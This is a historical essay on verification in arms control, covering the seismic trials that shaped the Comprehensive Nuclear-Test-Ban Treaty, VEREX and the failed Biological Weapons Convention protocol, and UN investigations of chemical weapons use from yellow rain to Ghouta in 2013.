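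Negotiators in 1963 could not have known this, because the research on surface waves was only just appearing and much of the later progress came from recording underground tests. The American military chiefs had made an extensive underground testing programme a condition of their support for the treaty, and over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

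## Two technical groups on verification: seismology and biological weapons

The Limited Test Ban Treaty left underground explosions legal, so governments that wanted a complete ban still had to work out how to detect them. In 1976 an international group of seismologists began working on the problem in Geneva. They had no authority to negotiate, and they met for twenty years, until a comprehensive ban was ready for signature. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts known as VEREX, short for "verification experts", did a similar job for the treaty that bans biological weapons, also without authority to negotiate. Diplomats then spent more than six years drafting an inspection agreement, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

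### A permanent group of seismologists

Seismologists had met occasionally at the disarmament talks in Geneva since 1958. In 1969 specialists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers, published a study through the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They judged that explosions of ten kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere, and they envisioned a worldwide network of 50 to 100 good stations. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), after another meeting in July 1973, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, decided that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. Console, an Italian seismologist, attended the 1973 meeting and later served in the group that came out of it.

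The two Swedes wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. Sweden proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the Geneva negotiating forum that later became the Conference on Disarmament created the Group of Scientific Experts. Its task was to specify an international system for monitoring earthquakes and explosions, which would need a network of existing and planned stations, links to carry their data, and centres to process it. In its third report to the Conference on Disarmament, the group described its purpose as making a comprehensive test ban easier to verify. Both superpowers, their allies and several neutral countries sent scientists.

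The group planned to collect and share data but not to rule on what the data meant. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* (Romney, Huszar and colleagues, 1986) explains that every participating country would have access to all the data and would decide for itself whether a nuclear test had taken place. The group thus avoided the argument that had split the experts of 1959, who could not agree on how many events would look suspicious. Carl Romney, who co-wrote the paper, had given Congress the pessimistic estimates of 1959.

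The group distinguished two kinds of data. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as its arrival time and amplitude. Level II was mainly the recorded waveform, which another analyst could check. In the 1970s stations sent their measurements by telex at about 80 bits a second, or less than one megabyte a day, which was too slow for sending waveforms. The system that eventually grew out of this work handles 36 gigabytes a day.

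### The three worldwide trials

The group ran three large trials, mostly using signals from earthquakes. Earthquakes happen every day and nobody has to declare them, so the seismologists could test almost the whole system without a nuclear explosion.

| Trial | Main period | Countries | Stations | Data centres | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 37 | 75 | 3 | Measurements only |
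| GSETT-2 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 34 | 60 | 4 | Measurements and waveforms |
| GSETT-3 | From 1 January 1995 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary (by August 1996) | 1 | Mainly waveforms |

For the first trial, the group borrowed the weather services' telecommunications network. Centres in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm collected the measurements, located each event and sent lists back to all participants. Preparations included adjusting the American centre's automatic detector to react at four times the background noise instead of three and to ignore some slower vibrations. Romney and colleagues found that these changes removed many false signals and lost none of the real ones in their sample.

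The weather network carried the data without distortion in many parts of the world, and most of the procedures worked, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986). But participation was uneven, with the Soviet Union supplying data from one station and China supplying none. Without waveforms, staff at a centre could not check a measurement they doubted.

The trial had no visible effect on the politics. In March 1986 some delegations insisted that the group's work was "organically linked" to progress on a test ban treaty, and others replied that such matters lay outside its technical job. The members drew up the full report on the trial by consensus for the Conference on Disarmament. It came out in August 1986, nineteen months after the last bulletin. That month the Soviet Union proposed that countries exchange waveforms as well, and the group designed its next trial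 around them.

GSETT-2 ran at full scale for 42 days in 1991, and its failures were more informative. The data centres, now in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, all received reports from the same network and compared their results every day. Yet only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins appeared in all four centres' results, and about 60 per cent appeared in at least three. The remaining 40 per cent appeared in only one or two. More than half of the reported signals could not be connected to any event. About a fifth of the reports arrived late, and most final bulletins missed their seven-day deadline by a day or two, some by more than two weeks.

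The progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) traces many of these problems to geography. About half of the stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up many European quarry blasts and rock bursts but covered Africa and South America thinly. Bigger earthquakes, which should have lined up along the edges of the earth's plates, appeared scattered around them. Stations on islands and coasts contributed far less than sensitive ones inland. The group also admitted that it had not yet studied how to identify the source of seismic events, fifteen years after governments had asked for measures "to detect and identify" them.

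For GSETT-3 the group replaced the four centres with one, at Arlington in Virginia. The disagreements of 1991 were a good reason to have one centre, though cost and better communications may have mattered too. The group divided the stations into a primary network, which sent data continuously, and an auxiliary network, which the centre could call on for more detail about a particular event. The system had to handle about ten times as much data as any existing seismic network, and it ran through its first year with only minor interruptions.

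Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, reports that where coverage was good, the network's performance matched theoretical predictions of what it would detect and locate 90 per cent of the time. This tested the theory only for selected regions. Ringdal, the group's scientific secretary from the start, also acknowledges that signing up countries took much longer than expected, and that many needed money or technical help from another government. The network still needed a lot of calibration before it could place events within 1,000 square kilometres. Data security was another weakness, since a state that wanted to hide a test might tamper with the records from its own stations.

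### What passed into the 1996 treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and negotiators took much of the seismic part of its monitoring system from the group's design. The group set out its plan for the negotiating committee in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994), dated 25 March, two months after treaty negotiations began. The plan called for about 50 primary stations, 100 to 150 auxiliary ones, a data centre in each participating country and a single international centre. The treaty provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations and the same kinds of centre. Under their mandate, as reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research organisation, the negotiators had to take the group's work "into account".

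Less of the trial's physical network carried over to the treaty. By August 1996, 32 of the 50 primary stations in the draft treaty were already running in the trial, but only 38 of the 120 auxiliary stations were. The group had expected the treaty to include most or all of the trial's 90 auxiliary stations. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996), the trial had used too many auxiliary stations in North America, Europe and Australia because those were available, while the treaty network's planners spread theirs more evenly.

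The Arlington centre kept operating until February 2000. It transferred its software to the treaty organisation's data centre in Vienna in stages, finishing in early 2002, and several of its analysts later worked on the treaty system. The treaty also has networks that detect sound in the air and the sea and collect radioactive particles. The seismologists did not design those networks, but they had shown that their system of stations, links and a central database could carry other kinds of data.

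Some of the disputes from 1958 ended in compromises that no trial could have produced. The international centre gives states data and analysis, but each state decides whether an event was a nuclear test. An on-site inspection needs 30 votes from a 51-member executive council, so neither the state that suspects a test nor the state under suspicion can decide alone. Inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, which is also the area within which the group aimed to locate an event. The experts in 1958 had expected inspectors to search about 200 square kilometres.

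The treaty is not in force because all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear reactors must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it; India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In mid-2026, the CTBTO Youth Group (2026), which belongs to the commission preparing for the treaty, was still writing about making the verification system ready for when the treaty "enters into force". The commission runs the network provisionally. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including the first, in 2006, which was probably smaller than one kiloton. But no state can demand an inspection under the treaty until it takes effect.

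### What the end of the Cold War explains

The trials had little influence on the timing of the treaty. GSETT-1 went well in 1984, but no negotiations followed because the Reagan administration had decided in 1982 not to resume them. GSETT-3 began a year after the talks opened, so it cannot have prompted them.

Political events fit the dates much better. After 1 October 1992 the United States, Britain, Russia and France were all observing a moratorium on nuclear tests (Kvaerna and Ringdal, *Monitoring a moratorium*, 1993). In August 1993 the nuclear powers agreed to have the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiate a ban, a decision that SIPRI called a crucial contribution to peace. That December 156 states backed the negotiating mandate at the United Nations (Acronym Institute, *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1996), and talks started in January 1994. Governments also had to decide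 in the spring of 1995 whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many states without nuclear weapons wanted a test ban in return for extending it.

Governments also decided what the treaty would ban on political grounds. The nuclear powers had argued for months over whether to allow very small explosions, and how small. France announced on 10 August 1995 that it wanted to ban even the smallest, and President Clinton took the same position the next day. The Acronym Institute describes this as the way out of a deadlock in which China rejected the American proposal to define zero as an explosion equivalent to four pounds of TNT. No seismic network could have detected such an explosion from a distance. If governments had limited the treaty to what seismologists could verify, it would have had a threshold, like the American proposal of 1960.

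Even then, one country could block the text because the Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, and India did so in August 1996. Australia took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which could decide by a vote and adopted it by 158 to 3.

### VEREX and the 21 measures

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can consult that state or complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and the US government suspected a military laboratory, but nobody had the right to inspect the site. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

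Many governments wanted to add verification to the convention, while the United States doubted that it could work. At a review conference in September 1991, they agreed to study potential measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth chaired the study group, known as VEREX, which was open to every party to the convention. It met four times between March 1992 and September 1993, for about eight weeks in all.

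The experts identified 21 measures, twelve of which did not require entering a site. Governments could monitor scientific publications and legislation, share information, track sales of equipment and cultures, and exchange declarations and notifications. They could also watch a site from satellites, aircraft or the ground, take samples outside it, observe it from nearby, and audit its records elsewhere. The nine on-site measures were exchange visits, interviews, visual inspection, checks of key equipment, audits, sampling, medical examinations of staff, and permanent monitoring by instruments or by people.

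Governments had given the experts six criteria for judging each measure. Three were how much useful information the measure gave, whether it could tell banned work from permitted work, and whether it could settle doubts about compliance. The other three were the technology and staff it needed; its financial, legal and safety implications; and its effect on research, industry and commercial secrets.

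No single measure could reliably show whether a state was complying. A declaration can be false, satellite images show only the outside of a building, and a sample containing anthrax may come from a laboratory that makes vaccines. The experts concluded that combinations of measures would work better, and that some of the measures could increase confidence that states were complying. They did not say whether any combination would be good enough, which was a political judgment.

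A made-up example shows why combining measures might help. Suppose that 1,000 laboratories and factories could produce a biological weapon and that one is doing so. One measure flags 80 per cent of weapons sites and 10 per cent of innocent ones, or about 100 innocent sites. If inspectors look only at sites that two such measures have flagged, they inspect about ten innocent ones, but their chance of finding the weapons site drops from 80 to 64 per cent. With three measures, they inspect about one innocent site and have a 51 per cent chance of finding the weapons site.

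This arithmetic works only if the measures' errors are independent, and in biology they often won't be. A vaccine factory with large fermenters will look suspicious both to someone auditing its purchases and to someone walking around it, for the same reason, so the second measure adds little. To find out how much a combination helps, the experts would have needed error rates from many ordinary sites, and they had almost no such data. Canada and the Netherlands carried out a trial inspection at a large vaccine factory, and Britain did one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, but there was nothing on the scale of the seismic trials. VEREX worked mostly from papers and its members' judgment.

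### The protocol and the American rejection

In September 1994 a special conference of the convention's members created the Ad Hoc Group, with a mandate to negotiate a legally binding agreement that could include verification measures. The group started meeting in January 1995. Tóth chaired this group too, and many of the VEREX measures reappeared in its work. By March 2001 he had turned a draft full of disputed passages into a compromise text of about 200 pages.

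Under this protocol, states would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other facilities. A new international organisation would have sent small teams to randomly selected declared sites to check that the declarations made sense. The host would have had a good deal of control over what the teams saw. The organisation could also have investigated a suspicious outbreak or facility.

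On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States rejected the text and that no redrafting would fix it. Other countries also had complaints, particularly about controls on exports of biological technology, but many had been ready to finish the talks on the basis of Tóth's draft. They decided there was no point in continuing without the United States. At the review conference that December, the United States tried to formally end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

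The United States mainly argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. A nuclear weapons programme needs rare materials and large, distinctive factories, but a biological weapons programme can use the same equipment as a brewery or a drug company. A small culture can grow into a dangerous quantity in days, and staff can sterilise the tanks before inspectors arrive. A government running such a programme would probably leave the site off its declaration. Inspections that found nothing might then give other countries false confidence.

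Defenders of the protocol replied that they had never promised certain detection. They argued that declarations and visits would make it harder to hide a programme inside an ordinary facility. A cheat would have to build secret sites, with more people and purchases to conceal, and would risk exposure if an investigation found something that should have been declared. This answer is reasonable for large programmes but much weaker for a small one, which could fit into a few rooms that nobody knew about.

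Experience in Iraq partly supports both arguments. United Nations inspectors first visited the Al Hakam plant in 1991. Iraq said the plant made animal feed, and the inspectors could not show that it was a weapons factory. In 1995 they confronted Iraq with suppliers' records of about 39 tonnes of imported growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. That was far more than Iraqi hospitals could have used, and in July Iraq admitted to an offensive programme. A combination of measures succeeded after a visit alone had failed, but it took four years and much more intrusive access than any country would accept in peacetime.

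American drug and biotechnology companies worried that inspections would expose their trade secrets. A manufacturer's most valuable property may be the strain of microbe it has bred and the method for growing it. An inspector who left with a few living cells might have the means to copy a product, and even photographs or a list of equipment could help a competitor. The American government had a similar concern about its biodefence laboratories, because describing what scientists were protecting troops against might also reveal gaps in that protection to an enemy.

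Supporters pointed to managed access, under which a host can cover equipment, log off computers and offer other evidence in place of whatever it wants to hide. They also pointed to chemical companies, which had been receiving international inspectors since 1997 under the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, chemical inspectors can set their instruments to report only whether a listed chemical is present. This is hard to do in biology because many of the organisms on any list of weapons agents also have legitimate uses. And the more a host covers up, the less inspectors can conclude from finding nothing. The American government complained both that the protocol was too weak to catch cheats and that it intruded too much on honest companies. These complaints were compatible, but making visits less intrusive would have made cheats even harder to catch.

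One secret experiment had produced evidence that negotiators could have used, but the talks were over before it became public. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that a Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory in Nevada to see whether such a plant could escape notice. The agency used harmless bacteria and equipment bought on the open market.

### The Working Group since 2022

For the next two decades, members of the convention discussed laboratory safety, disease surveillance and national laws, but they did not negotiate on verification. In December 2022 a review conference set up a Working Group to develop measures to strengthen the convention, including on compliance and verification. The group is open to all parties and works by consensus. It was asked to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but governments gave it meeting time until the end of 2026.

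The chair of the BWC Working Group circulated the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) on 1 October 2025. Its main recommendation on verification is to create another working group, which would consider on-site and off-site methods, compulsory declarations, investigations and possibly a permanent organisation. The new group would also decide which "measures previously identified" deserve another look, presumably including those on the VEREX list. The chair repeats the old finding that a combination of measures could give more credible evidence than any one alone. The new group would again need consensus. It would report to the review conference after next, probably in the early 2030s, since these conferences normally meet every five years.

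The draft adds a new element by encouraging states to run trials of verification measures, "in close cooperation with the relevant industries", and report their findings. But participation is voluntary, and no central body would design the trials or make the results comparable. The convention's support unit has four staff and would grow to seven under the draft, mainly to do other work. By comparison, GSETT-2 needed more than 100 people in the national data centres alone.

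States are supposed to report every year on their high-containment laboratories, vaccine production and other relevant activities, but the existing data are poor. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites the support unit's count of 113 reports for 2025, of which 74 were restricted and 39 were public. The article responds to President Trump, who told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead work on "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". It argues that software could compare reports, trade records and publications and suggest questions for human analysts. Software could not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory, and if it was trained only on public reports, it would mostly be used to check the states that publish them. The article proposes a one-year voluntary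 pilot using public data.

The Working Group's December 2025 session ended with only draft reports, according to the Georgetown article, and members had four more meetings scheduled for 2026. A report adopted by consensus would go to the next review conference, due by 2027, or to an earlier special conference. Since the draft only makes recommendations, the governments at that conference would still have to agree to create the new group. The draft leaves in place the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate to negotiate, so in theory states could go back to drafting a binding agreement without a new study.

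### Did the trials make the difference?

The seismologists ran large trials with real data and got a treaty, while the biologists ran a few small inspections and did not. The trials may not explain the different outcomes, because the two cases differ in several other ways, some of which also explain why only the seismologists could run large trials.

An underground explosion in Russia shakes the ground in other countries, so a seismometer in Norway can record it without Russian permission. A well-run biological weapons laboratory emits no comparable signal. Biological inspectors therefore need access to sites, whereas seismologists often need only better instruments. Seismic methods are also easier to test, because earthquakes provide thousands of test events. A biological trial requires persuading companies and armies to admit outsiders, and it will still include no violations unless a government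 stages one.

Commercial secrecy was a serious obstacle for the protocol but barely an issue for the seismic network. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, because the chemical industry also had secrets to protect and still helped design the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993. Many governments had first tried out inspections in chemical plants. This fits the idea that trials help, but chemical weapons are also easier to identify than biological ones.

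The end of the Cold War improved the prospects for both subjects at about the same time. VEREX finished in September 1993, one month after the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate a test ban. The friendlier political climate therefore explains why both sets of negotiations started, but not why only one produced a treaty. Events later in the decade matter more to that difference. The test ban took two and a half years to negotiate, while the biological talks lasted six and a half years before they failed. By then, a new American administration that was sceptical of arms control agreements in general had taken office.

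If the test ban talks had lasted as long as the biological weapons talks, they would have run until the middle of 2000. By then India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, in May 1998, and the United States Senate had voted against ratifying the test ban treaty, in October 1999. Talks still under way then might well have failed. The best argument for the seismic trials is that they saved time. When the political opportunity came, the seismologists had a network design that participants had tried out and argued over for years, while the biological negotiators had a list of measures and had to work out the details during the talks.

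Even this probably gives the trials too much credit, because the test ban negotiators also had a simpler problem and a firmer deadline. Nor did a tested verification system persuade every senator. Some voted against the treaty because they thought very small tests would go undetected, and others because they wanted the United States to stay free to test.

Better trials would still be useful in biology, because nobody knows how often inspectors using a combination of declarations, records and visits would mistake an ordinary vaccine plant for a weapons factory, or miss a real one. A useful trial would send several teams independently to the same sites, as the four data centres of 1991 all analysed the same earthquakes, and the hosts would stage violations at some of them. If the teams mostly agreed and found the violations, the American objection of 2001 would be much weaker. If they didn't,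 governments could stop spending years on measures that don't work and put the effort into investigating suspicious outbreaks.

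## United Nations investigations of chemical weapons use

During the 1980s, the United Nations sent small teams of specialists to investigate whether armies were violating the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The seismologists and biological experts, by contrast, studied ways to check rules that did not yet exist. The protocol lets states possess these weapons and has no procedure for investigating violations. During these investigations, diplomats were already working on a treaty to abolish chemical weapons.

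The treaty talks began before any of the investigations. The disarmament forum in Geneva set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980 and gave it a new mandate in 1982, according to a United Nations committee report from that year. The United States and the Soviet Union had broken off their separate talks in 1980 and had not resumed them.

### Yellow rain

In 1980 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports of chemical attacks in South-East Asia and Afghanistan. The vote was 78 to 17, with 36 abstentions, according to *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024). Western countries supported the inquiry, and the Soviet Union and its allies opposed it.

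Most of the accusations came from the United States. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, accused Soviet-backed forces of attacking Hmong villagers in Laos and Khmer Rouge fighters in Cambodia with trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce. Refugees described a yellow substance that fell from aircraft like rain. The United States eventually listed about 400 alleged attacks from 1975 to 1982 and separately accused the Soviet Union of chemical warfare in Afghanistan.

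The Christian Science Monitor, in *For the Record (6)* (1981), reported that UN experts could neither confirm nor refute the charges of chemical weapons use. None of the accused governments would cooperate, so the experts never reached the site of an alleged attack. They went to Pakistan and Thailand instead, to interview refugees and collect blood and urine. Two Hmong refugees said the yellow powder had fallen on them only two weeks earlier, but doctors found that their skin condition was a fungal infection at least three months old. Most of the samples contained no detectable chemical warfare agent, and the experts could not confirm where samples from the war zones had come from.

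The US State Department's *Report on UN Chemical Weapons (CW) Experts* (1982), a diplomatic cable, reproduces the experts' conclusions. They could not say that the allegations were proven, but they would not disregard "circumstantial evidence suggestive of the possible use of some sort of toxic chemical substance".

The yellow substance was almost certainly the droppings of wild honeybees. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson 2008) reports that a British government scientist examined a sample under a microscope in January 1982 and saw that it was mostly pollen. At least 100 other samples from the region were also mostly pollen. In March 1984, Meselson and two colleagues stood in a shower of droppings in Thailand that left hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The bees were flying too high to be seen easily from the ground. Meselson, a Harvard biologist, is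 defending his own discovery, but government investigators from six countries also could not tell the refugees' samples from bee droppings.

The evidence for the poisons was also weak. A university laboratory in Minnesota reported trichothecenes in nearly 40 per cent of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims, but a US Army laboratory found none in 251 environmental samples. A 1987 military intelligence report then showed that the Minnesota laboratory had also reported positive results for 24 of the 146 people in the comparison group, none of whom were alleged victims. A positive result from a refugee was therefore little evidence of an attack.

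Without access to Laos, the UN team could not collect its own samples or look for bomb fragments. But the pollen was in samples that had already left Laos, and the bees were also in Thailand. Investigators could have found the explanation without crossing the border if they had considered a natural cause.

### Six days in Iran

Iran first told the United Nations on 3 November 1983 that Iraq was using chemical weapons against it. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar was already discussing a mission to inspect damage to civilian areas. When he consulted Iraq, it replied that the UN should concentrate on carrying out a new Security Council resolution on the war. Iran repeated the accusation in many letters, and the press reported that doctors treating Iranians abroad had not ruled out chemical injuries.

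In March 1984 Pérez de Cuéllar sent four specialists to Iran. In 1982 the Assembly had passed a broader resolution, by 86 votes to 19, asking him to investigate possible violations of the Geneva Protocol anywhere, but he did not cite it. In his note introducing the United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984), he instead appealed to the humanitarian principles of the UN Charter and "the moral responsibilities vested in his office". He may have done this to get around the Soviet objection to the resolution.

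The specialists were a Swedish defence chemist, a Spanish army doctor, an Australian weapons scientist and the head of the Swiss defence ministry's unit for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They served as individuals. Pérez de Cuéllar asked them to determine, as far as possible, whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Iran and, if so, what type and how extensively, but not who was responsible.

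The specialists arrived on 13 March and the next day examined nine damaged bombs and one unexploded bomb at two sites near the front. The steel casings were only one or two millimetres thick, too weak for an ordinary high-explosive bomb, and the specialists concluded that the bombs were meant to burst in the air and scatter liquid as spray and vapour. The unexploded bomb was leaking. Volunteers from Iran's Revolutionary Guards removed its fuse and drew off some of the liquid while the specialists watched. The specialists then packed the samples themselves and took them to Tehran, where detector paper indicated mustard gas, which blisters the skin and damages the eyes and lungs.

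Laboratories at Umeå in Sweden and Spiez in Switzerland each received one sample, and Spiez stored a third as a reserve. Both laboratories identified mustard gas, but the Swedish chemists put its purity above 98 per cent and the Swiss just below 90. Neither sample showed any trace of fungal toxins, the poisons at issue in the yellow rain allegations.

The doctor on the team, Manuel Dominguez, examined about 40 patients in Ahvaz and Tehran. Most had the inflamed eyes, darkened skin and large blisters that mustard gas causes. The gas also attacks the bone marrow, and one 24-year-old man whose white blood cell count had dropped to a twentieth of the normal level died that night.

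The evidence for a second chemical was less direct. On 18 March, the day before the specialists left, Iranian officials urgently asked them to return to Ahvaz to see victims of an attack the previous day. They also gave the specialists a liquid that a Revolutionary Guard had reportedly collected from a leaking bomb. The specialists asked to see pieces of the bomb, but the officials said there wasn't time. Both laboratories found tabun, a nerve agent, in the liquid. The Swedish chemists estimated that it made up more than 75 per cent of the liquid, and the Swiss about 50 per cent.

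The specialists had only Iran's account of where this liquid came from, but the patients' condition supported it. The patients had pinpoint pupils, tremors and nausea. In one man's blood, an enzyme that nerve agents block was at about a quarter of the lowest normal level. To fake this attack, Iran would have had to obtain tabun and poison its own soldiers with it.

The specialists reported on 21 March. They concluded unanimously that aerial bombs had delivered mustard gas and tabun, but said they had too little time and too few resources to judge how widely these agents had been used. They did not mention Iraq in their conclusions, although they recorded Iranian witnesses' descriptions of Iraqi aircraft. SIPRI considered one attack, on 13 March, conclusively verified, and thought the report made Iran's claims about at least six others much more credible.

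### When the reports named Iraq

The Security Council responded on 30 March with a statement by its president that "strongly condemns the use of chemical weapons reported by the mission". The statement, which Iran quoted in a letter that the United Nations (2002) later circulated, did not say who had used the weapons. In the spring of 1985 Dominguez examined more Iranian soldiers in European hospitals. *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war* summarises his findings, which also did not name Iraq. He found that mustard gas had again been used, possibly with hydrogen cyanide, in bombs that most of the patients said had come from aircraft.

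A mission that visited Iran from 26 February to 3 March 1986 unanimously concluded that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons "on many occasions", according to *Iraqi use of chemical weapons 'on many occasions' asserted by specialists*. The Secretary-General's note in the United Nations' *Rapport de la mission envoyée par le Secrétaire général* (1986) described the 1984 mission as an inquiry into Iraqi use, although that mission's instructions had not named Iraq. Later in March 1986, the Security Council's president issued another statement, the first to name Iraqi forces.

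The 1986 mission also warned that the attacks had intensified despite the UN's appeals. On 9 April 1987 Iran's foreign minister addressed the negotiating forum in Geneva. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, records Iranian claims of new mustard gas attacks beginning the next day. In March 1988 a chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in Iraq killed thousands of people.

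These reports could do little to deter Iraq. The test-ban calculation assumes that a state gains from cheating only if nobody notices, but gas helped Iraq on the battlefield whether or not its use was detected. The UN's findings would have deterred Iraq only if other governments had been willing to punish it, and some of them preferred an Iraqi victory to an Iranian one.

### A permanent power to investigate

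Both superpowers initially opposed the missions to Iran. The arms control scholar Jez Littlewood, quoted by Jakob and colleagues, says the Soviet Union apparently thought that the Security Council, where it had a veto, should decide on any investigation. He says the United States hoped that Iraq would defeat Iran and was prepared to ignore what Iraq was doing.

Opposition had ended by 30 November 1987, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 42/37 C without a vote. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to investigate any possible use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons reported by a UN member, "in order to ascertain the facts of the matter", and to report promptly to all members. He did not need the Security Council's approval, so no permanent member could veto an inquiry. According to Jakob and colleagues, the scale of the attacks on Iran and public pressure apparently changed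 governments' minds. Soviet policy on inspections was also changing that year.

The Security Council backed the new arrangement in resolution 620 of August 1988, according to *Key Documents for the Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Experts wrote detailed guidelines in 1989, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 1990. Governments nominate experts and laboratories to a list, which by November 2024 held 638 experts available for missions and 92 laboratories. The Secretary-General still cannot force a government to admit an investigation team.

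Since the war between Iran and Iraq, the UN has used this mechanism three times. In 1992 Mozambique's government accused rebels of a chemical attack, and a UN team could not establish whether it had happened. Armenia asked for an inquiry the same year to clear itself of an accusation by Azerbaijan, and investigators found no evidence of chemical weapons. The third case was Syria in 2013. No Secretary-General has yet used the mechanism for a suspected biological attack.

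### What the findings contributed to the treaty

Export controls came first. A SIPRI fact sheet on the 1984 mission already mentions new controls on chemicals that could be used to make mustard gas and nerve agents. In 1985 Australia brought together the main exporting countries to coordinate their national controls without a treaty, and the Australia Group still meets. Because the mission had identified mustard gas and tabun, governments knew which ingredients to watch. But the United States might have imposed controls without the mission's findings, because it had publicly accused Iraq of using chemical weapons on 5 March 1984, a week before the specialists set out.

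In January 1989, representatives of 149 states met in Paris at a conference that President Reagan had proposed the previous September. They reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol, declared their support for the Secretary-General's investigations and urged the negotiators in Geneva to finish the chemical weapons treaty quickly. Their declaration was a political commitment and did not name Iraq. After five years of UN reports and the photographs from Halabja, few governments could plausibly argue that the Geneva Protocol was working.

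The negotiators took more than another three years. The usual explanation for their success is that relations between Washington and Moscow improved, and the dates support it. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted a 1984 American proposal for short-notice inspections of any site where another state suspected a violation. In 1990 the two countries agreed to destroy most of their stockpiles. In May 1991, soon after a war in which American troops had prepared for Iraqi gas attacks, President Bush dropped his demands to keep a small stockpile until other countries joined and to retain the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. The negotiators completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in the late summer of 1992.

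The UN investigations had some influence on the convention's text, though they did not start the negotiations or settle the disputes about inspection that delayed them for years. The convention set out its own procedure for investigating alleged use and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors carry it out. It also requires the OPCW to work closely with the UN Secretary-General if an allegation concerns a country outside the treaty. The General Assembly seems to have seen the UN's role as a stopgap. In a resolution quoted in the 1989 UN guidelines, it asked for prompt investigations and also urged states to curb the spread of chemical weapons until the convention was ready.

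### Ghouta, 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area outside Damascus. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. A UN team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström was already in Damascus, partly because the Syrian government had asked for an inquiry into an earlier attack that it blamed on rebels. The team reached Ghouta five days after the rockets hit.

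The mandate of Sellström's UN team let it establish whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not who had used them, as Global Issues' *U.N. Team Confirms Syria Chemical Attack but Not Culpability* (2013) explains. On 30 August, before the team reported, the United States published an intelligence assessment blaming the Syrian government, and it threatened air strikes. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. On 14 September the two powers agreed on a framework for destroying them, and Syria submitted its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon published Sellström's report on 16 September.

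Al-Bab's *Syria and chemical weapons*, a list of the main documents, dates the report 13 September, so some governments may have known its contents before they made the deal. But the report cannot have prompted the threat of force or Russia's proposal, which both came earlier. Syria and its ally Russia were trying to prevent American strikes on Syria.

The report gave an account of the attack that did not come from a party to the war. Ban called the results "overwhelming and indisputable". Eleven days later the Security Council adopted resolution 2118, which explicitly called for the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons programme (Global Issues, *Accountability crucial to ‘truly relegate’ Syria chemical weapons to history*, 2021). The resolution made the bargain of 14 September binding. The report did not produce that bargain, but it probably made the resolution harder for any member to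 oppose.

Western officials told The Moscow Times (2013) that the report's technical details clearly showed that Syrian government forces were responsible, though the inspectors could not say so. Human Rights Watch used the rocket trajectories in the report to point to a Syrian military base.

### Why mandates leave out the culprit

Resolution 42/37 C does not forbid the Secretary-General from trying to identify the perpetrator. Jakob and colleagues consider attribution at least implicit in the general mandate, but they expect each mission's instructions to depend on the request, the circumstances and the politics at the time.

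One reason for leaving out attribution is that a team needs permission to enter, and a government that expects to be blamed may refuse, as the accused governments did over yellow rain. In Syria, the government controlled the airport and the roads. Attribution also requires different evidence. Chemists can identify sarin from a few grams of soil, but to find out who fired it, investigators may need to know where the rocket was launched, which units were there and who gave the order. Much of that evidence comes from witnesses with a stake in the answer or from intelligence agencies that won't show how they got it. Finally, a finding of guilt puts pressure on the culprit's allies, who may be permanent members of the Security Council.

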